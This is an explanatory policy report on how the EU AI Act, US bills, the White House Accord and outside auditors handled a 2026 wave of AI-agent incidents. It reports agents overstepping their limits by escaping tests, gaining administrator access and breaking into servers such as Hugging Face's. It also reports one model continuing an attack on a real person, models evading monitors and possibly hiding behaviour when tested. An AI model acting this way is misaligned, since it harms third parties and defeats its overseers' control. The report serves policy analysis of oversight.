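Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's definitions support him, because OpenAI neither placed a model on the market nor put a system into service when its agents escaped. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others in the course of business, and putting a system into service means supplying it for use, or using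 it oneself, for its intended purpose.

There are also practical reasons to exclude research. Developers often have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and they may test less if every test brings the full set of legal duties. The exclusion lets university laboratories and small firms experiment without needing lawyers first.

### The case that the Act still applies

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Bot Mutiny reports that the incident affected customers in the EU.

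The comparison makes sense as policy, because the people harmed by an escape didn't agree to take part in the research, but it has less support in the Act's text. An effect on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exclusion because of such an effect. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial much better than an accident.

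A second argument is that the Act imposes duties before a model's release, which would be odd if the model had no legal existence until then. The Article 55 duty to assess systemic risks covers a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends. The Act's recitals say that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, and they mention models that copy themselves. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the large initial training run as the start of the model's life.

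On this view the Commission would be enforcing the duty to assess risk, and the escape would be evidence that a company had assessed it badly. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is better than the official's because it relies on a duty that the Act actually contains. But anyone making it has to explain why a general duty to consider risks from development should override an exclusion written specifically for development. The duty and the exclusion are compatible if Article 55 covers the development only of models that later reach the market. A provider would then have to account for development risks when it released a model, but would have no such duty for a research model that it abandoned.

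The Commission's position is strongest for models already on sale. The exclusion ends once a model is placed on the market, and testing the model later does not obviously restore it. Whether the exclusion covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face break-in, could therefore depend on when OpenAI first offered it in Europe. The same question arises for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's incidents, but not for the internal research model.

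A research accident can also cast doubt on whether a company has met its duties for the models it sells. For example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. If that access could have reached the files of a released model, the AI Office could ask whether OpenAI had protected that model properly, without needing to claim any power over the research model that got in.

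*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but that doesn't settle whether it had to, because a company can report an incident out of caution without accepting that it was obliged to.

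No court has ruled on this. Scannell is probably right about models never offered to anyone, and the Commission about models that customers could already use. It is less clear who is right about models on their way to release, and the outcome for OpenAI may depend on what each model did during the break-in.

### Models that stay inside the company

These readings have different consequences for a developer's internal use of its models, the stage at which the summer's incidents began.

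| Reading of the Act | Model in testing before release | Model the company never releases |
|---|---|---|
| The exclusion covers everything before release | No duties under Article 55 | No duties under Article 55 |
| The Act applies after an escape | Enforceable once the escape affects the EU market | Probably the same |
| Duties cover the whole life cycle | Risk assessment and security during development | Unclear, since the Act defines a provider as a company that puts a model on the market |

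Suppose the sales-report agent from the earlier example ran on a model its developer had built but never released, and the supplier's server was in France. Preparing a sales report is ordinary office work, so the exclusion for research and testing does not clearly apply, but the developer has not put the model on the market either. Under one of the Act's recitals, the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights.

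The recital would probably exempt the sales report, but it may not exempt a model that writes most of the code for the developer's commercial products, since the company could hardly provide those products without it. A broad reading of "essential" would bring much of the internal use at leading developers under the Act. However, a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot create duties by itself.

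The official's compromise would give companies a reason to secure their tests, since they cannot know which test will go wrong. But it would let the AI Office enforce the Act only after an agent had reached someone else's computers. It also would not help if a model did its damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The life-cycle reading would let officials ask about such risks earlier, provided the company planned to release the model. A developer could still avoid most of the rules by using its most capable model only internally.

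OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to more than this by signing the code of practice, which covers risks from internal use. The Commission can judge them against those commitments when it assesses their compliance, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes.

### Whether the AI Office can test the models itself

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen said most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the skills to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández adds in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission and that Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos.

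That is less than half the 100 people whom the code's lead drafters wanted in the safety unit. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does not have to enforce a law. The AI Office's safety staff also have to read safety frameworks, model reports and incident notices, and an investigation of two of the world's largest AI developers would take up much of their time.

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel for two-year terms, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the code's safety chapter. Panel members can advise on methods for evaluating models and, if the Commission appoints them to do so, carry out an evaluation. But the panel is advisory, and most members work in universities, so it cannot replace a permanent group of testers.

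The office could probably run a limited evaluation of a released model with help from outside experts. It would find it much harder to do what AISI does and keep building new tests as models become too capable for the old ones. By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, so its ability to carry one out remained untested.

In the two current cases, reading the records may matter more than testing a model. The AI Office needs to know what the agents did, which models they ran on, and what the companies' staff noticed and when. Under Article 91, it can request these records without running any tests, if they are necessary to judge whether the company complied with the Act. Engineers who can read an agent's logs may be enough for this work.

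Testing an internal model would raise the legal dispute again. Article 92 gives officials access to a "general-purpose AI model", and a company could refuse by arguing that its research model doesn't meet the Act's definition. The Commission would then have to win that argument before its staff could examine the model.

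## Congress from June to September 2026: disclosure, a duty of care and a proposed ban

Between June and September 2026, members of Congress proposed three controls on frontier models: disclosure backed by outside audits, a legal duty of care, and a ban on the most capable systems. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have suspended state AI laws and replaced them with almost nothing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, now offered federal rules in exchange.

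### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Much of it deals with jobs, cybersecurity and research, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows. Title I of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains the duties on developers.

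Those duties resemble California's SB 53 and would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day of a breach counted as a separate violation.

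The draft defines incidents much more broadly than California does. It counts any loss of control and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if nobody is hurt. The sales-report agent's break-in to a supplier's server would probably qualify if the agent ran on a frontier model. An incident in which a user tricks a chatbot into breaking one of its safety rules might also qualify. This happens constantly, so CAISI could receive far more reports than it could read.

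Large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by CAISI, to examine them twice a year. It would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Mitigation is good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Read as a comparison of averages, the test is:

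probability of benefits × their size > probability of catastrophe × its size

Suppose a model will almost certainly bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. Most people would probably want a stricter test, especially since those who suffer the damage may not share the benefits.

The draft protects these auditors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a reason to be careful, so the main incentive left is the threat of losing their licence.

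In return for these duties, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws would continue to apply. The duties on developers and the audits would also expire after three years. Because companies would have a year to hire their first auditor, the audits might last only about two years.

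Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state rules into a ceiling. His objection is stronger for future state laws than for existing ones, since the draft's requirements for audits and incident reports go further than California's. Supporters argued that one national baseline would help innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

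A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil-society and labour groups, but called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action.

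### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the four colleagues who had helped them release the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, and the bill's text supports this (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It revises the draft's rules for frontier developers, keeps much of their wording, and leaves out the parts on jobs, cybersecurity and research.

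| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Those regulating model development | Those on frontier-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
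| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |

The bill divides developers into three tiers. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish a report on each new model it releases. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish a framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. For a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a licensed organisation must also judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

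Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focused on a "handful of companies" and spared start-ups. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. An independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model but used it only internally, earning almost nothing, would therefore have just the basic duties. This is a serious omission because outsiders know least about internal use.

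The Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The sponsors evidently expected training runs to grow until the threshold covered too many developers. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 do not exceed the current threshold, so the regulator might need to lower it.

The incident rules are better suited to autonomy risk. Unlike California's law, the bill requires developers to report stolen model files or a loss of control even if no one is killed or injured. It does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. The bill drops the June draft's category of failed safeguards, which was too broad.

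For the largest companies, the licensed organisation must report at least every six months and send its findings to the company and the government at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the organisation has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

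The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days. A longer one would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power covers a model that nobody outside the company can use, which export controls may not. But the threshold for using it is high. The Secretary must identify a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. Break-ins by agents at a few companies might not meet that threshold.

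The developer can ask for a hearing, but the same Secretary decides the result, and courts can hear only constitutional challenges to the first order until a longer one replaces it. A developer could therefore lose several weeks of sales to a mistaken or political decision. However, the bill makes these orders the government's only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit informal requests and sudden licence demands like those of June 2026, although officials could still cite a different danger, such as espionage.

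The bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's but permanent. It bars "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, and a state could argue that its existing law imposes nothing new. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which shows that the sponsors intended to preempt them. Preemption would take effect immediately, but companies would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, so the public could have less protection than before for part of that year. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside the three subjects the bill covers.

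### The Senate's duty of care

In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach, according to a Reuters report of 11 September summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state laws. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

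The duty would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In practice, a developer would have to look for foreseeable ways its model could cause a catastrophe, take reasonable precautions, and revise them as it learned more. The law would not list the precautions, so a company building an agent could limit the agent's internet access, monitor its actions and test whether it stops on command, or use other methods that worked as well.

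American courts already judge carelessness in ordinary accidents. One approach comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a company should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

If live monitoring costs $5 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand, it prevents $10 million of expected damage a year. A developer that refused to pay for it would be careless. But nobody can yet estimate that reduction in risk with any confidence.

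A judge would therefore rely heavily on other evidence, such as what competitors do, what the company promised in its framework, and whether its staff had seen warning signs. Following industry practice helps a defendant but does not rule out liability, because a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI would have had trouble defending its conduct before the Hugging Face break-in, because it had left monitors off and one of its teams had seen a warning sign. But the break-in was not a catastrophe, so a court might find that a duty limited to catastrophic risks did not apply.

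The duty's effect would depend largely on who enforced it. In a typical lawsuit, an injured person has to show that the company's carelessness caused the harm, and a decision can take years. An agency could demand records and order changes before anyone was hurt, if Congress gave it that power. It could also publish guidance, so that developers would not have to wait for a court to learn what counts as reasonable. The phrase "with the goal of", if read generously, might protect a company that could document good intentions but had done poor work.

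The power to block releases would partly make up for the slowness of lawsuits, but as reported it applied to releases and would not have stopped an internal test like OpenAI's. The negotiators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz emphasised biological and nuclear threats, which mostly involve misuse.

### A ban on superintelligence

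On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

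The sponsors also target systems with dangerous abilities. Their examples are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

Under the proposed ban, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

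These definitions arguably describe products already on sale. The summary does not specify which humans a system must match or how many tasks count as a broad range, so a model that writes, translates, programs and does mathematics as well as an average adult could qualify. An unauthorised cyberattack has also already occurred, when Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database during a test.

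The sponsors respond that current systems are the problem. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the break-ins disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Casar argues that companies have already built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". The sponsors also point out that all three companies had promised to pause or stop development if they could not make it safe.

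This is a reasonable answer for the dangerous abilities. A law against agents that attack strangers' computers should cover the agents that have done it. But it does not justify the first definition, under which a harmless model could be illegal just for being good at many things. It is also unclear what a company would have to do about a model with dangerous abilities. The announcement includes such systems in the ban itself, so the company would have to withdraw the model. The summary has the department supervise the removal of those abilities, so the company could repair the model and keep selling it.

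A law that targeted ability would make it difficult to repair security flaws, because the skill that lets a model break into a server also lets it find the flaw for the server's owner. A rule based on what models do unasked would be better. It could distinguish Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack in AISI's replay, from the models that did, although models that recognise a test might still hide how they would otherwise behave.

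The pause has no fixed end. A president who opposed the department could prolong it by leaving the department unstaffed, or end it quickly by approving weak rules. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, objected that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but their summary does not make the American pause depend on other countries agreeing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill had, but noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon both already opposed data centres.

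### Why the bills did not reach a vote

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act may not have been one of the 11. Saxena mentions a measure with the same main features, but LegiScan's record of the FRONTIER Act lists only its introduction and referral to two committees.

A bill that clears committee may never get a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders control the schedule. Johnson saw little need for a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only control it needed was a strong and smart president. His opposition gave Republicans a reason to avoid the subject, and Congress would need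 a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

Lawmakers who wanted a bill disagreed about whether it should override state laws. The main House and Senate proposals both would, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed that if the federal standard was too weak. A stronger standard risked losing Republicans who wanted industry to lead. Cruz, who chairs the committee, had cancelled a drafting session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. In September he was working on another but did not know whether he could get both parties to agree.

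Time was also short before the November elections. The Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, did not expect a proposal to be ready for a vote and said there were other priorities. This only partly explains the delay, since the House found time on 16 September to pass a bill on data centres' electricity costs.

On 29 September, the day the largest AI companies signed their accord with the White House, one senator blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Supporters had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The outcome is therefore not evidence of how many senators would have voted for the reviews.

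## The White House Accord and outside auditors, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the accord covers models the companies already train and sell. In one page of text, plus signatures, the companies promise to control their own models and to let an outsider check whether the controls work.

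### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a close account of the text. Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
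2. An internal team has the authority to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve.

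Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the clause on unintended hacking follows disclosures by three signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta). The clause fits the summer's break-ins better than the binding laws do. California's SB 53 mostly applies only after someone is hurt, and the EU AI Act may not cover tests. The accord applies from training onwards and does not require an injury, so it would cover the sales-report agent that broke into a supplier's server.

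But no developer can yet guarantee that its models will never do this. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 continued its attack even after the researchers made clear that the target was a real person. An auditor would therefore have to decide, without a figure from the accord, how many break-ins in how many thousands of runs mean that the controls have failed.

The second layer depends on executives listening to the internal team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The day before, however, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. A company can evidently police itself some of the time, and the outside auditor and the board committee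 are there for cases when it doesn't.

### Who wrote it and who signed

The accord was largely the work of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to his conversation with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to a Politico report summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

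Zuckerberg and Huang signed it, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch.

Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta had refused. The White House accord has no legal force, so it avoids Meta's objections to the code. It may also lead to more change at Meta than at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which had already promised in the EU code to let outsiders test their models. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

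### If a company breaks its promise

The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Earlier the same day he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth, which made the White House less likely to punish a company that failed to comply.

A broken promise could still have legal consequences under other laws. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so California could penalise a developer that wrote the four layers into its framework and then ignored them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated broken privacy promises as deception and could try the same argument here, though it would have to show that the promise misled consumers. The administration can also pressure companies informally. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks in June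 after the Commerce Department restricted them, and other companies may take a moral obligation to the president seriously as a result. But that pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, and a company can't know in advance what would trigger it.

Critics wanted obligations that do not depend on the companies' goodwill. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of incidents like the summer's hacks would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. The accord does little about that race, because signatories that check their models carefully can still release them as fast as before.

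The companies mostly presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. David Sacks took it as evidence that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

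### The order that changed the word

Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September that is separate from the accord. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Trump asked Congress to write the term into law. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the legal definition of artificial intelligence stayed the same.

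The change of name makes the debate harder to follow. In their proposed ban, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar use "superintelligence" for systems that match or exceed people across many tasks, while the White House's term "super intelligence" also covers a program that sorts job applications.

### The SI Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

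Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how company audits work. The vice chairs are three people Trump appointed to other posts in 2025: Emil Michael to run research and engineering at the Pentagon, Scott Kupor to run the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson to run the FTC.

The force's job is to help the government coordinate with companies and others involved in AI, and to keep America's lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Those aims can conflict. If an auditor found that a company's controls were failing, the obvious remedy might be to delay its next model, which could reduce that lead.

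CAISI's staff test models, while the SI Force brings together senior officials. None of the accord's four layers gives CAISI a role, because each company chooses its own auditor. To check an auditor's conclusions, the force would need technical help from CAISI or from an intelligence agency such as the NSA. Clayton's position makes it easy to get that help from an intelligence agency. The June executive order on testing models before release had already given the NSA the central role in judging them, and the choice of an intelligence chief to lead the SI Force moved AI policy further toward the intelligence agencies.

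### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no timetable until the SI Force met the six companies. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
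| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline on the list without an auditor having examined anything. The controls have no common deadline either, since each company only has to announce its own timetable. Companies need only "aim" for the board meeting.

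The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and an auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. Each company could also write standards it already meets, so all six could pass their audits with very different levels of safety.

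### What an auditor would have to find

A financial auditor can check a sample of invoices because a few small mistakes rarely matter. Break-ins by AI agents are rare, and a single one can matter a great deal. In July, Anthropic's first search of its records found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Suppose each incident took up one run, and an auditor read some of the runs at random. The chance of finding at least one incident would be:

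1 − (1 − share of runs read)^3

An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the three incidents. A 95% chance would have required reading about 89,000 runs, or 63% of the total. Anthropic's own search missed a fourth incident.

Testing the company's monitoring would be more useful. The auditor could feed it records of past break-ins, mixed with harmless runs, and count how many it flagged. This would have been revealing at Anthropic, where one monitor would have missed Mythos 5's PyPI attack. The auditor would also need to check that the monitors were switched on. OpenAI's were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and an outsider could have discovered that without special knowledge of AI.

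The auditor therefore needs access to internal tests as well as finished products, and it needs to be able to report what it finds to someone other than the managers who ran the tests. By the time the White House set its deadlines, Anthropic and OpenAI had each given outsiders access on terms that partly meet these needs.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in models) and Goodfire (which works on interpretability).

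| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

METR's terms at Anthropic seem better for finding unexpected problems. Someone with an employee's access might come across a warning sign like the one OpenAI's leaders failed to grasp before the Hugging Face break-in, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope might never see it. Much depends on how broad the scope is. Four organisations with different skills may also notice things that one would miss.

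OpenAI's terms for publication are looser too. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so a right to remove confidential information could apply to much of a report. A delay could also matter if the report concerned a model about to go on sale. Still, the right to publish is valuable, and the accord does not require it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not typical of all Anthropic's outside testing.

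Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR can tell the public more than bank examiners can, because their findings are normally secret. But the examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

It is unclear whether these arrangements satisfy the accord, which allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December list requires an auditor. Evaluators usually study a model's abilities and behaviour, but the accord's third layer is a check on whether the company's controls work, which also requires examining its staff, records and decisions.

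### Too few auditors, and who pays them

METR's presence at both companies suggests that few organisations can do this work. If each of the six signatories wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. In June the whole safety unit of the EU's AI Office was only slightly larger. Candidates would need to understand how frontier models work, and AI companies pay very well for that knowledge. Large accounting firms have far more people and could check whether a company followed its procedures, but most of their auditors could not judge whether a model had fooled its monitor.

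Legislators had planned to give the auditing profession more time. Illinois does not require audits until 2028, and the main federal bills of 2026 would have given companies about a year to hire a verification organisation. The six signatories had four weeks from the day the White House published the deadline. Companies that already work with outside evaluators may meet it by extending a contract. The others might have to hire whichever auditor is available.

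The word "hire" implies that each company will pay its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them, and the accord does not define independence. METR and its fellow assessors face similar but subtler pressure even if they take no money, because a company can withdraw their access. Transluce, for example, found evidence on the open web that agents apparently from OpenAI had attacked an Education Department website. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving access to an organisation that had embarrassed it, but Transluce could now lose that access if it embarrasses OpenAI again.

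The rules for auditing company accounts offer a partial solution. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting services, Congress passed a law in 2002 requiring a committee of independent directors to choose and pay a listed company's auditor. The law also created a public board to inspect audit firms. The accord includes a similar committee but no inspection board, so nobody outside the company will check whether an AI auditor did a careful job. The committee may also be weak where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg has long held most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who blocked a release would be opposing someone who could replace them.

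Publishing the auditors' reports would help with both problems, because other researchers could see which firms did thorough work, and a company would find it harder to choose a lenient auditor. The auditors could leave out details that would help an attacker, as AISI does. The accord says its layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but under the reported terms the auditor answers to the board, and nobody has to publish a report by a set date.

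### The accord and the EU code

Like the accord, the EU's code of practice is voluntary for companies. Much of the difference between them comes from the law behind the code.

| | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind it | None | Article 55 of the AI Act |
| What outsiders examine | The company's controls | The model, with exceptions |
| Who receives the results | The company's board | The AI Office |
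| Testing before release | Covered from training onwards | Covered by the code, but the Act may not apply |
| Penalty for a broken promise | None | A fine, if the company also broke the Act |

Microsoft and Amazon do not have to explain why they stayed out of the accord, whereas a company that refuses to sign the code must still show the Commission that it complies with Article 55. The code is also far more detailed, and it requires a company to judge the risks acceptable before going ahead. The accord has no such requirement, so a board could read an alarming audit, order repairs and release the model before they are finished.

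The accord's one real advantage over the code is that its auditors examine the company's controls, whereas the code's evaluators test the model. A company could pass those tests while leaving its monitors off during internal experiments. The AI Office can ask about this, but it has few staff and its authority over research is disputed. An auditor already inside the company would be more likely to notice.

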